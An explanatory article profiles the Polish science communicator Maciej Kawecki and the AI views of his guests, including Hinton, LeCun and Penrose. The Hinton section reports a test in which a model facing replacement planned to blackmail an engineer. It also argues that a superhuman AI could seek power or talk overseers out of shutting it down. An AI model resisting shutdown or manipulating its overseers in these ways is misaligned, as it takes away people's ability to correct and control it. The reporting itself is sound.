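# Maciej Kawecki's science programmes on artificial intelligence and its risks

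## Who is Maciej Kawecki, what programmes does he make, and who watches them?

Maciej Kawecki is a Polish lawyer who worked on data protection law before he became a science communicator. He runs two video channels on which he interviews scientists. This Is IT is a Polish science and technology channel on YouTube, and This Is The World carries interviews under English titles. His guests include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. He has also made documentary films and published *Titans*, a book of interviews with scientists about the limits of knowledge.

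Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system, and people can worry about it without expecting superintelligence soon.

### From data protection to interviews

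The fullest account of Kawecki's career is *Maciej Kawecki*, an undated biography from an agency that has an interest in promoting him because it offers him to companies as a speaker. According to the agency, at the age of 29 he coordinated changes to over 160 Polish statutes to bring them into line with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on how companies and public bodies may use personal data. The agency credits this work for his place on a 2018 list of the most influential Poles. He was a European Union Digital Ambassador from 2022 to 2024, and he won a Fintech Award in 2022 and the SME Economic Award at the European Economic Congress in 2024.

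The agency's job titles and counts of statutes are easy to check, and it has little to gain by inventing them, but its superlatives are less reliable. It ranks Kawecki among the first people in history to hold in-depth conversations with dozens of Nobel laureates and winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Journalists have interviewed Nobel laureates for more than a century, so the claim can be true only on a very narrow reading. The agency also mentions that the Nobel Committee has repeatedly accredited him, but accreditation gives a journalist access and is not a judgment of their work.

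The agency names five of his guests: Hinton, LeCun, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, the biochemist David Baker and the physicist Michio Kaku. Only Hinton and LeCun are AI researchers, though Baker's field, protein design, now relies heavily on AI. The list suggests that Kawecki covers science generally, with AI as one subject among several, but five names in a sales text cannot show what share of his episodes concerns AI.

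Kawecki's way of arguing is easier to see when he is the one being interviewed. Krężelok interviewed him in *Środowisko naukowe musi się czuć niezależne* ("The scientific community must feel independent") for TVP.Info, the news site of Poland's public broadcaster, as the country was changing its science minister. Kawecki called the institutional side of Polish science completely ineffective and gave a legal explanation. He said the statute on the Polish language prevents the National Centre for Research and Development, a state funding agency, from considering applications in English, so Polish experts review them all. Poland has no experts in some very new fields, so good projects get bad marks and the money goes to projects that were bound to fail. Reviewers are also anonymous. Applicants who ask who judged their proposal get a number, and may even speak to the reviewer on the phone without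 learning a name, so Kawecki concluded that nobody is held responsible for a careless review.

He wanted Poland to change the language statute and bring in reviewers with no ties to the country. If the facts are as he gave them, that part of his case is hard to fault. His complaint about anonymity is weaker. Funders and journals commonly withhold reviewers' names so that reviewers can be frank about powerful colleagues, and he did not weigh that benefit against the loss of accountability.

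Kawecki blamed politicians for the forced change of management at IDEAS NCBR, a state AI research centre, but he also blamed scientists and the public. He criticised scientists for rigid hierarchies and for having so few women in senior posts. He said research gets only about 1% of GDP because the public does not ask for more. He also pointed to Polish talent in quantum physics, where he named the physicists Piotr Wcisło and Michał Parniak and spoke of world leadership. He proposed that schools and universities work together to find exceptionally gifted children from primary school onwards. In support, he said that people in the United States put the share of geniuses at up to 8% of the population, a high estimate for which he gave no source.

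### The films

This Is The World is also the name of a documentary studio. The agency credits Kawecki as co-author of two earlier documentaries, *The Master* and *The Greatest Mind on Earth*, and announced a third for 2026, *The Godmother of Silicon Valley*.

Audiences have been able to see the third film since at least June 2026. The Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California, scheduled a screening for 2 June, according to its event announcement, *The Godmother of Silicon Valley*. The announcement credited the film to the This Is The World studio and named Kawecki as executive director. He and the film's subject, Esther Wojcicki, were to answer questions afterwards. Funcheap's event listing, also titled *The Godmother of Silicon Valley*, advertised free entry and now marks the evening as past. A free museum screening is not evidence of a release in cinemas or on a streaming service.

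The film runs for 37 minutes. Wojcicki is a teacher and journalist, and the mother of Susan Wojcicki, who worked at Google and YouTube, Anne Wojcicki of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, and Janet Wojcicki of the University of California, San Francisco. The Computer History Museum presented the film as an account of how her teaching, which encouraged curiosity and independence, influenced the culture of the technology industry. The film is therefore about education and Silicon Valley, and only indirectly about AI. The agency had also promised Hollywood figures in the cast, including James Franco, but the museum's publicity focused on Wojcicki and her family.

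### How many people watch

The agency says the two channels have a combined audience of 1.5 million users in Poland and the United States, but it does not date the figure or define "user".

For comparison, the Polish popular science channel SciFun, which Dariusz Hoffmann started in 2011, had 1.24 million YouTube subscribers in January 2026. Astrofaza, Piotr Kosek's Polish channel on astronomy and space, had 595,000 in October 2025. If Kawecki's 1.5 million "users" were subscribers, his two channels together would have about a fifth more than SciFun and two and a half times as many as Astrofaza. But the agency would probably have said "subscribers" if it meant that. The figure seems more likely to be a sum of accounts across several social networks, which would count a person who follows Kawecki in three places three times. It could also be the number of people who saw at least one video over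 some period, which would be an even looser measure because a single popular clip can supply much of the total.

Even a reliable subscriber count would be a poor guide to how much people watch Kawecki's channels. SciFun's videos have about 249 million views and Astrofaza's about 204 million, although Astrofaza has less than half as many subscribers. That is roughly 200 views per subscriber for SciFun and 340 for Astrofaza, and Kawecki's channels could fall anywhere in that range or outside it. Channel-wide totals also don't show how many people watched a conversation about AI and how many came for the physics.

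The size of the American audience is even harder to estimate. The public event that a Californian institution held for the film in Mountain View is some evidence of interest in the United States, but not of a regular following there.

### Prizes

The agency also reports that Kawecki received a Grand Video Award in 2024, but it doesn't name the category or the winning video. The Krzysztof Kieślowski Film School, in *Grand Video Awards Nomination for a Video by Our Alumni!* (2024), described the awards as a national competition that *Press* magazine runs for creative and original audiovisual work. According to Marketer+'s *Rusza 10 edycja Grand Video Awards* (2024), a jury was to choose the winners of that year's contest, the tenth edition, in ten main categories, with special prizes for the channel of the year and the viewers' favourite. One category covered education, science and technology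 and another covered video conversations, so an interview with a scientist could plausibly have been entered in either.

According to a notice from the Oxford Mathematical Institute, someone called Dawid won in the video conversation category for a video in Polish. The notice omits Dawid's surname, the year and the interviewer's name, so it doesn't confirm that the conversation was Kawecki's.

Other Polish science channels have done well in the same competition. Astrofaza won the popular science category in 2017 with a film about black holes, and SciFun was nominated in 2016. A win for Kawecki would therefore be respectable but not unique. It would also be a prize for craft, since the aims listed by Marketer+ are to honour the most innovative video makers, promote the best Polish online work and bring creators together with brands, and do not include factual accuracy.

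The agency says Kawecki was nominated in 2024 and 2025 for the Grand Press, a Polish journalism prize it likens to the Pulitzer. It does not say he won.

### A study of his authority

Kawecki is one of three cases in a research project whose outline has been published by Poland's National Science Centre (NCN). The principal investigator, Robert Radziej, wants to know how science communicators build and keep scientific authority on social media. He describes Kawecki's field as law and digital technologies. The other two cases are Tomasz Rożek, who combines physics with science journalism, and Paulina Górska, who works on climate and the environment.

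More and more people encounter science on their phones, where platforms reward content that is short, immediate, emotional and visually appealing. Communicators who ignore these incentives lose viewers, but following them may lead to simplifying until the science is wrong. Radziej's project starts from this tension and asks how the three strengthen their credibility online, reconcile accuracy with popularity, and respond to pressure to simplify.

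He plans to analyse 300 to 500 posts from platforms such as YouTube, Instagram, X and LinkedIn, and to interview communicators at length. His methods include rhetorical analysis, which examines how a text persuades, and linguistic pragmatics, which examines what speakers do with words in a given situation, such as using a question as a warning. They also include critical discourse analysis, which connects language with power and status, and multimodal analysis, which covers images, sound and layout as well as words. For a post announcing an interview with a Nobel laureate, these methods might show how much of the post's authority comes from the guest's prize, the presenter's own knowledge, and the photograph of the two together.

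Kawecki is a good test of this because he trained in law, while many of his guests are physicists or computer scientists. Much of his authority on their subjects presumably comes from having them as guests. His agency promotes him that way, naming famous guests near the top of his biography. Radziej's material could settle whether his posts also rely on guests for authority.

The sample is better suited to close reading than to statistics, since an even split would give 100 to 170 posts per person, or a few dozen per person on each of four platforms. The planned analysis treats likes, comments and shares as rewards that shape what communicators publish. It does not include interviews with viewers, so it can show how Kawecki tries to earn trust but not whether viewers trust him or come away with a correct idea of AI. The outline has a 2025 registration number and reports no findings yet.

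## What do the AI researchers he interviews say about its promise and dangers?

On 29 June 2025 Kawecki published an eight-minute interview with Geoffrey Hinton titled "The Godfather of AI: A New Species Is Emerging — And We Can't Stop It". Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn by changing the strength of their connections. He told Zhao (2025) that he had always planned to retire from Google at 75, but timed his departure so he could speak freely, and that he now sees warning people about AI as his mission. He has given that warning in many interviews, and the argument below comes from longer ones he gave during this period, not from Kawecki's.

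### Hinton on losing control

Less than a month after Kawecki's video, Hinton made his case in *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), an episode of the One Decision podcast co-hosted by the former British intelligence chief Sir Richard Dearlove. He explained that programmers write code that tells a neural network how to learn, but the network draws its knowledge from data, so an engineer who dislikes the result can't fix it by editing a few lines. Hinton compared training a network to raising a child, where rewards and punishments help but good examples matter more.

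Digital systems can also pool what they learn in a way people can't. Geoffrey Hinton describes how this works in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. Many copies of one model run on different machines, each seeing different data. Each copy calculates how to change its connection strengths, and then all of them adopt the average change. If the model has a trillion connections, the copies exchange roughly a trillion bits. People have to teach each other by talking or demonstrating, which is far slower. The averaging works only between copies of the same network, but Hinton told One Decision that a small network can also learn by imitating a larger one's predictions, a method called distillation.

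Hinton said that an AI system given the goal of getting from Britain to North America can derive the goal of getting to an airport. The argument for loss of control applies the same reasoning to power. An agent with more resources, which nobody can switch off, has a better chance of achieving almost any goal, so a capable planner has a reason to seek control even without malice or being asked to. Hinton's example was a test in which researchers let a model read emails about an engineer's affair and told it that the engineer was about to replace it. The model came up with a plan to blackmail him. This is good evidence that a model can find such a plan, but because the researchers designed the situation to make blackmail an attractive option, it doesn't reliably indicate how often a model would do so in ordinary use.

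Kate McCann, Hinton's other host, asked him whether people could just turn an AI system off at the wall, which he called the obvious sensible question. He answered that a system much more intelligent than people could talk the person in charge out of pressing the off button, or interfere with whatever the button controls. Another of Kawecki's guests, Tomasz Czajka, a Polish software engineer who used to work at SpaceX, gave a further reason. According to TubeGraph, a site that publishes machine-made summaries of videos, Czajka said that AI systems are easy to copy and can spread across computers around the world, so there can't be a single off button. That is truer of small models than of the largest ones, which need data centres whose owners can disconnect them.

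Hinton's best-known comparison is between AI and a tiger cub, which makes a lovely pet as long as you can be sure it won't want to kill you when it grows up. He thinks any AI smarter than people would be able to wipe them out, so their survival would depend on its not wanting to, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a language model learns from human writing rather than inheriting a predator's instincts. But the argument from goals doesn't depend on instincts, and it is the better reason to worry.

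Hinton is less certain about the outcome than the title of Kawecki's video might suggest. He does believe that nobody can stop the development of AI, which is one way to read the title. He told One Decision that AI has too many good uses in healthcare and education for anyone to give it up, and that countries will not let others inspect their servers, so he rejected Dearlove's suggestion of something like a disarmament treaty. But he disagrees with the other reading, that nobody can stop the new species from taking over. In the Nobel Prize organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he called people who think takeover is inevitable crazy, along with people who are sure that everything will be fine. He guessed then that there was a 50% chance that AI smarter than people would arrive in between four and 19 years, or between the end of 2028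 and the end of 2043. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* that Hinton still expected it soon.

Hinton proposes research into how to make AI benevolent. He told One Decision that governments could cooperate on this even if they compete on everything else, because none of them wants AI to take over, just as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to avoid nuclear war. He would choose training data more carefully, since developers now train chatbots on whatever they can find online, including the diaries of serial killers. He also hopes that the countries and companies with the most resources will build benevolent systems strong enough to keep malicious ones in check, though this can only help once someone has worked out how to make AI benevolent. Still, CEOInterviews reports that he is more optimistic than he was a year or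 two earlier about designing AI that will "care about us".

Hinton treats misuse by people as a separate and more urgent danger. In the Nobel transcript he listed fake videos that corrupt elections, more convincing phishing emails and the design of new viruses. He told RNZ (2025), a month before Kawecki's video, that arms-exporting countries were probably already working on swarms of killer drones. None of this requires superintelligence. He worries less than others do about biased decisions, because researchers can freeze a model and measure its bias, whereas people change their behaviour when they know they are being measured. This advantage would disappear if models also changed their behaviour when measured.

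### LeCun on what language models lack

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, was a vice-president at Meta when Kawecki interviewed him in early 2025. Roger's Note's *人工智慧之父:人工智慧需要物理學才能進化* ("Father of AI: AI needs physics to evolve", 2025) is a Chinese translation of the conversation. It gives the host's name incorrectly as "Matt Keki", but introduces him as a science writer and former EU digital ambassador, and the host mentions his own interview with Penrose. By "physics", LeCun meant the everyday knowledge that things fall when you let go of them, which babies have at about nine months and cats even sooner.

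He told Kawecki that today's systems are still very stupid and that people overrate them because they handle language so well. They don't understand the physical world, have no lasting memory, and can't really reason or plan. Language is the easy part because a dictionary contains a limited number of words. A model can't predict exactly which word comes next, but it can give every word a probability and learn from that. Nobody knows how to do the same for every picture that might come next in a video.

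His example is a camera that pans slowly across a room. A system can predict that the camera will keep turning, but not which species of plant is about to appear or what the person in the corner looks like. A system trained to predict every detail wastes resources on the unpredictable ones. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), first converts the video into an abstract description that omits those details and then predicts how the description will change. A JEPA system can still contain transformers, the type of network used in today's chatbots.

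He also offered Kawecki a calculation. Developers train a large language model on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are roughly words, at about three bytes each. That comes to nearly 10¹⁴ bytes, more than anyone could read in a hundred thousand years. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have carried about two megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

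So a small child has seen about as much data as the largest models have read, and LeCun concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. The arithmetic is fine, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so a byte of visual data usually adds much less information than a byte of text. Children who are blind from birth get none of this data and still learn to reason and plan. Later in the conversation, LeCun told Kawecki that the amount of information in a message depends on who interprets it, which is a reason not to compare vision and text by counting bytes.

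LeCun's observations about robots are more persuasive. Chatbots can pass the bar exam, but no robot can do what a cat does, and no car can teach itself to drive in about 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can. Czajka told Kawecki that the problem is solvable, according to TubeGraph, partly because robots can practise in realistic simulations. LeCun was still criticising AI in April 2026, when he told an audience that "AI sucks," according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He also told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that today's models are useful and have a market, but will not lead to human-level intelligence.

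LeCun and Hinton use the same example to discuss planning. LeCun told Kawecki that to get home from New York, you need to get to the airport, so you need to get down to the street, so you need to stand up from your chair. He said nobody knows how to make a machine plan at all those levels. Hinton thinks AI systems already derive such subgoals. Much of their disagreement about danger depends on who is right, because a system that can't plan far ahead can't plan to take control.

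But LeCun is trying to build the planner that he says is missing, and if he succeeds, its absence will no longer be a reason for calm. He told Kawecki that people would set the planner's goals and that it would have something like fear or elation, because it could predict whether it would succeed. Nobody, he said, would build in anger or jealousy. This does not answer Hinton, who worries about goals that a system works out for itself rather than emotions that engineers install.

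Kawecki asked LeCun about emotions, the supply of training data, the Chinese company DeepSeek and Europe's place in the race, but not about an AI takeover. LeCun explained his view of the dangers more clearly in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, where he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else" and complained about people who want to lock AI systems up for security reasons. He made a similar case for openness to Kawecki, and criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for keeping their research secret. Hinton thinks it is crazy to release a large model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone can then retrain it to do harm. These fears may both be justified, in which case any policy that reduces one danger increases the other.

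Hinton told One Decision that a neural network gives each word a large set of features, and that the features of neighbouring words adjust to each other until they fit. This is how people can guess the meaning of an invented word from a single sentence, such as "she scrummed him with the frying pan". He thinks this process is what understanding is, in both people and chatbots. His account is a good reply to the people he had in mind, who think understanding means translating sentences into formal logic. LeCun, who has spent his career on neural networks, doesn't hold that view, and Hinton's account doesn't settle whether a model that has only read about frying pans could safely pick one up.

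Kawecki asked LeCun what he would have done differently, a question he said he had once put to Hinton at a press conference. LeCun regretted coming about ten years late to the training method behind today's chatbots. He guessed that Hinton might talk about his long search for the brain's learning algorithm. When the Nobel interviewer asked Hinton the same question, Hinton said he wished he had worried about the existential threat sooner.

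### Penrose on computation and understanding

Roger Penrose, whose interview with Kawecki appeared on 22 February 2025, thinks Hinton and LeCun are both working on something that can never be intelligent. TubeGraph's summary of the interview contains mistakes, such as counting David Baker's Nobel Prize in Chemistry among the physics prizes, but the argument it describes is the one Penrose has made since *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

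It starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any consistent set of rules for proving statements of arithmetic, meaning rules that never prove both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, which in effect means "these rules cannot prove G". If the rules did prove G, they could also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. Consistent rules therefore can't prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true.

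Penrose's next premise is that a person who understands the rules can see that G is true, and so knows something the rules can't prove. He says a computer can't go beyond its rules like this, because it only follows them and doesn't know why they are true. He concludes that understanding is not computation. He also thinks that intelligence requires understanding and that understanding requires awareness, so he would call today's systems "artificial cleverness". They remind him of mathematics students who are good at repeating what they have learned. He believes consciousness is a physical process, but one that depends on undiscovered physics that no algorithm can calculate.

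Czajka, also speaking on Kawecki's channel, criticised the step about seeing that G is true. As TubeGraph summarises it, he pointed out that Gödel's proof shows only that G is true if the rules are consistent. A computer can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, you have to know that the rules are consistent, and Gödel proved in a second theorem that consistent rules of this kind can't prove their own consistency. People are no better off, because they can't prove that their own reasoning is consistent either. Penrose argues that mathematicians can tell by insight that their axioms are sound. But insight has failed very good logicians. Gottlob Frege built his account of arithmetic on principles he thought were purely logical, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

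Wrigley, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, also argues in *Gödel and the nature of the mind* that the theorems do not rule out the mind being a computer. The objection defeats Penrose's proof, though the mind could still be non-computational for some other reason. Penrose's supporting example is also outdated. He used chess positions that a person immediately recognises as a draw, while the programs of the 1980s and 1990s calculated for hours and rated their own side as winning. Czajka said that modern programs recognise these positions at once, so all they needed was a better algorithm.

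Kawecki's interview with Penrose also drew a 92-minute rebuttal, Doom Debates' *Roger Penrose is WRONG about Gödel's Theorem and AI Consciousness* (2025), from Liron Shapira, a volunteer with the campaign group PauseAI who fears that AI could cause human extinction. Machines could be dangerous even if they never understand anything, and a campaigner has reason to respond because viewers might conclude otherwise. A chess program beats people without knowing what a game is, and Hinton's argument applies to any system that is good at choosing actions that achieve its goals. According to TubeGraph, Penrose told Kawecki that AI already does many tasks better than people. Anyone who accepts this can worry about loss of control without deciding what understanding is.

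Penrose thinks the greatest risk is that people will believe machines are conscious. Hinton said in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, "I believe they're already conscious." In his conversation with One Decision, he imagined a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. Someone puts a prism in front of the lens, so the arm points to one side of an object. If the chatbot then says it had the subjective experience that the object was off to one side, Hinton thinks it is using the words exactly as people do. It may be, but a machine that has learned from human writing would use those words correctly whether or not it felt anything.

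### *Titans* and AI's results in mathematics

Kawecki's book *Titans* touches on the same dispute. According to Holistic News' *The Limits of Understanding the World*, one of the book's interviewees describes language models as little more than machines that predict patterns brilliantly but have no awareness. The article does not name the speaker or connect the book's conversations with the filmed ones, so it is unclear whether *Titans* reprints them. The article states in a heading that AI "still understands nothing", but says more cautiously in the text below that nobody fully knows what intelligence is.

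If the remark about patterns means that language models can't do original intellectual work, it is out of date. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which pairs a language model with a program that checks its proposals, found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than any mathematician had. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, each solving five of the six problems with written proofs. Olympiad problems have known solutions, so they test reasoning more than discovery.

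If Penrose's remark is about awareness, these results have no bearing on it, and he can still call the machines clever. But mathematics was his main example of something that requires understanding, and AI has now found results that people who understood the subject well had missed. It is hard to name a mathematical task that still requires the kind of understanding he meant. The results count against LeCun's claim that these systems can't really reason, but much less against his point about the physical world. Czajka's prediction to Kawecki that computers would begin to reason abstractly by 2030 was too cautious.

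### What the guests hope for

Czajka has the most ambitious hopes for AI. According to TubeGraph, he predicted that personal computers would outperform their owners intellectually by 2030, that there would be more intelligent robots than people on the streets by 2035, and that computers would control most of the economy by 2050, with people becoming observers more than participants. He suggested seeing AI as humanity's successor, and a gradual move from biological to digital intelligence as an escape from pain and death. But in the same interview he called it a big risk that training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intended.

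LeCun gave Kawecki more modest examples. He said that deep learning already helps doctors find breast cancer in mammograms, and that he advises a start-up founded by a younger colleague in radiology, which hopes to expand from diagnosis to guiding treatment. The networks he developed from 1988 onwards, first for reading handwriting, now help cars brake automatically for obstacles.

Baker, another of Kawecki's guests, designs proteins and has described the work in other interviews. A protein's shape largely determines what it can attach to, so someone who can design the shape can make a molecule that blocks a toxin or a virus. *Nobel Prize Winner David Baker Is Using AI for Good at UW* (Williams, 2024) reported that Baker's team at the University of Washington uses AI to create molecules that do not exist in nature, some to fight disease and some to break down waste. According to Science Friday,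 some AI-designed molecules have worked as snake antivenom.

When GEN, a biotechnology magazine, asked Baker to separate hype from reality, he said that scientists can now design proteins on a computer. But a medicine has to do much more than bind to its target. Companies must be able to manufacture it, and it must stay stable in the body without causing unwanted side effects. He said that whether designed proteins will revolutionise medicine depends on a better understanding of biology.

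## What does Kawecki himself tell viewers about chatbots and work?

Kawecki mostly asks the questions on his own channels, so viewers hear more of his guests' opinions about AI than his own. His biographies and the listing for his talk on ChatGPT contain no forecast from him about which jobs will disappear or what people should learn instead. They give some idea of how he frames the subject, and his guests have made claims about work that are specific enough to check.

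### The talk on ChatGPT

Kawecki gave the talk "Chat GPT. Już nie twórca a stwórca?" (roughly "ChatGPT: no longer a maker but the Creator?") at TEDxPUT, a local event under licence from the TED conferences (PUT is Poznań University of Technology). The video's entry in Class Central, a directory of online courses, is titled *Chat GPT* and gives no date or description. Nauka w Polsce's *Cztery lata temu ChatGPT zadebiutował na rynku* (2026) ("ChatGPT came onto the market four years ago") says OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public, in Poland as elsewhere, on 30 November 2022, so the talk can't be earlier than that.

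The two Polish nouns differ by one consonant. A *twórca* is anyone who makes something original, such as a painter, a composer or a YouTuber. *Stwórca* usually means God, the maker of the world. English uses "creator" for both, so the joke is hard to translate. *Twórca* is also the word for an author in Polish copyright law, and lawyers generally hold that only a human being can be one. Even calling a chatbot a *twórca* is therefore a large claim, and of the two words, this is the one with practical consequences for people who earn their living by writing or drawing.

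Class Central's heading is worded slightly differently, "Od twórcy do stwórcy?" ("From maker to Creator?"). It suggests a gradual change, while the video's title suggests the change may already have happened. Both are questions, and a speaker could use either to argue that chatbots have godlike powers or to mock people who think so.

TubeGraph quotes one of Kawecki's guests, Professor Duch, as saying that AI "is a system that creates new statements", not the "planetary gramophone" imagined by the Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem, which would only repeat what it had learned. The comparison suited Kawecki, who is president of the Lem Institute. Duch is right that chatbots produce sentences nobody has written before, but a program that shuffled words at random would do that too. The harder test is whether the new statements are true or useful, as FunSearch's cap set was.

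### A tool in human hands

The closest thing to a statement of Kawecki's outlook is his European Financial Congress biography, also titled *Maciej Kawecki*. It describes technology as a powerful tool, but only a tool, which people should use to change the world for the better. The biography is promotional and written in the third person, but speakers usually write or approve such texts, so it probably reflects how he wants audiences to see him.

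If AI is a tool, then whoever uses it is responsible for the result. This view suits phishing emails and fake videos, where a person decides to deceive someone, but it fits badly with Hinton's argument, in which the system derives goals that nobody gave it. Someone who held strictly to the tool view would have to treat loss of control as a product defect. Kawecki may not hold it that strictly, since he published Hinton's interview under a title about an unstoppable new species, but a title is meant to attract viewers and isn't good evidence of what he believes. He didn't ask LeCun about a takeover, though one interview is too little to show that he leaves the subject to his guests.

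He also speaks about AI to businesses. The European Economic Congress' *Talking about AI* lists him as a speaker at a past edition, and *Maciej Kawecki*, the speaker agency's biography, says he will inspire organisations to rethink their digital strategies and prepare for a future shaped by AI. Companies want advice they can act on, which gives a paid speaker a reason to present AI as something to prepare for, whereas alarming videos do better on YouTube than videos about preparation. The two markets could entirely explain why the biographies and the video titles differ in tone, so the difference doesn't show that his views changed between 2023 and 2026.

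### Automated decisions and the law

Kawecki's record on regulation is clearer than his opinions about it. According to the Polish Patent Office's biography, *Maciej Kawecki*, he worked on the GDPR as head of the data management department at the Ministry of Digital Affairs from 2017 to 2019. The GDPR generally bars organisations from leaving a decision with serious effects on a person entirely to a computer. One of its examples is rejecting a job applicant online with no human involvement. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but even then the person can usually ask for a human to review the decision.

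The GDPR protects people from decisions that machines make about them, but it does little for people whose work machines take over. A company has to answer for using an algorithm to reject a translator's application, but not for ending its hiring of translators because it uses a chatbot.

Chatbots also make it difficult to honour one of the GDPR's older rights, which lets people demand that an organisation correct false information about them. In a database that means changing an entry, but a neural network, as Hinton explained, has no such entry. In September 2023 Poland's data protection authority announced that it was investigating a complaint from a man who said ChatGPT had produced false information about him and that OpenAI had not corrected it.

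### His guests' claims about work

Kawecki interviewed an OpenAI engineer whom TubeGraph names only as Szymon. Szymon spoke of GPT-5 as a future model, so the interview took place between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. He hoped for an "automatic scientist" that could confirm scientific claims or find mathematical proofs. He said the obstacle was that models had some chance of making a mistake at every step of their reasoning.

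A little arithmetic shows why this matters for any long job. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and it never notices them. Its chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to about 0.90. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step has taken the model from usually failing to usually succeeding. A chatbot that is useless for a job this year may therefore be close to doing it well, so present failures are a poor guide to which jobs are safe. Checking helps too, because a system that catches its mistakes can make more of them and still succeed. Szymon's hope has held up well in mathematics, where AI has already found results that experts missed. But a diagnosis or a business plan is harder to check than a proof, so success in mathematics doesn't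 guarantee success in medicine or business.

Programming is a good test of what happens when AI speeds up part of a job. Szymon mentioned that Microsoft was helping to build OpenAI's technology into products such as GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

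One explanation is that writing code is only part of making software. If it takes a third of a team's time and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes

2/3 + (1/3 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 0.79

of the original time, so the team can produce about 27% more. That is close to the 30% in the study, though the one-third is an assumption, and some of the extra code may simply have been of little use. Either way, a measure of how much code AI writes greatly overstates how much of a programmer's job it has replaced. The gap could narrow quickly if AI also took over testing, reviewing and deciding what to build.

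Krzysztof Geras, who develops AI for medicine, made a more cautious claim. TubeGraph summarises him as saying that the public's perception of AI had moved faster than the science over the previous year, and that the availability of useful models was a "revolution of artificial intelligence for the average person" more than a revolution in the field. For work, this is only partly true so far. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. Most viewers of a Polish-language channel presumably work outside the US, so these figures may not describe them.

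Czajka forecasts that computers will control most of the economy by 2050. A 2026 survey can't refute this, but an economy in which one employee in six uses AI every day is still far from that. Computers could reason abstractly sooner than he expected, so he could be right about what machines will be able to do and still be wrong about how soon employers will reorganise around them.

In 2016 Hinton made such a forecast about Geras's own field, saying that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists a decade later. AI has become good at reading scans, but radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. Hinton's forecast was wrong because he treated one task as the whole occupation, and anyone who tells students which professions to avoid is likely to make the same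 mistake.

Whether Polish workers benefit as much as English-speaking ones depends partly on how well chatbots handle Polish. Szymon told Kawecki that GPT-4 did better in Swahili than GPT-3.5 had done in English on some tests, and that its Polish fell between its English and its Swahili. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 supports this. On a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English, 82.1% in Polish and 78.5% in Swahili, while GPT-3.5 scored 70.1% in English. Exam scores don't directly measure performance at work, but the 3.4-point gap between English and Polish suggests that language alone would not protect Polish jobs for long.

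### Illusion, dependence and who sets the limits

Szymon explained ChatGPT's success to Kawecki. He said that OpenAI had to make the model available to everyone, because using it inside the company did not have the same effect, and that the chat format created the "illusion of conversation with a live person". This illusion makes the product easy to use, since everybody already knows how to hold a conversation. It also encourages people to trust a chatbot or confide in it as they would in a person, and could lead them to take machines for conscious beings, as Penrose fears.

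Duch hoped that AI would protect people from their own "stupidity", and gave addiction to computer games as an example. The idea appeals to parents, and a chatbot could remind a child to stop playing. But the company that runs the chatbot may earn more if the child keeps talking to it, so the child could become dependent on the chatbot instead. Somebody also has to decide what counts as stupidity, and some adults will not want a machine to decide that for them.

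Szymon told Kawecki that the public should decide the ethical limits on AI democratically, and that OpenAI's role was to provide technology for collecting people's opinions. This is better than a company deciding alone, but OpenAI still sets the limits if it chooses the questions and can ignore the answers. Binding rules have to come from legislatures, and Geras also discussed the need for regulation in his interview.

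Szymon added that smarter models are better at staying within the limits they are given, citing GPT-4's improvement on GPT-3.5. Following instructions better helps when the instructions are good, but it also makes a model more useful to someone with bad intentions, unless the model has learned to refuse harmful requests. Both models were also much less capable than people, so comparing them doesn't show how a system smarter than its supervisors would behave.

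He was also confident that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor at the time, had no control over the company, and said this independence kept decisions about powerful AI away from a corporation that answers to investors. He had a point about formal control, but Microsoft could still put pressure on OpenAI because it could hire away most of the staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and Altman was back at OpenAI within five days.

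Szymon was more careful about superintelligence. He thought it was basically impossible to predict when it would arrive, but wise to prepare for AI becoming smarter than the smartest people before 2030, even if the probability was small. Insurance follows the same reasoning, since a small chance of a very large loss can justify paying a premium today. This gives viewers a reason to take loss of control seriously without first settling the argument between Hinton and LeCun.
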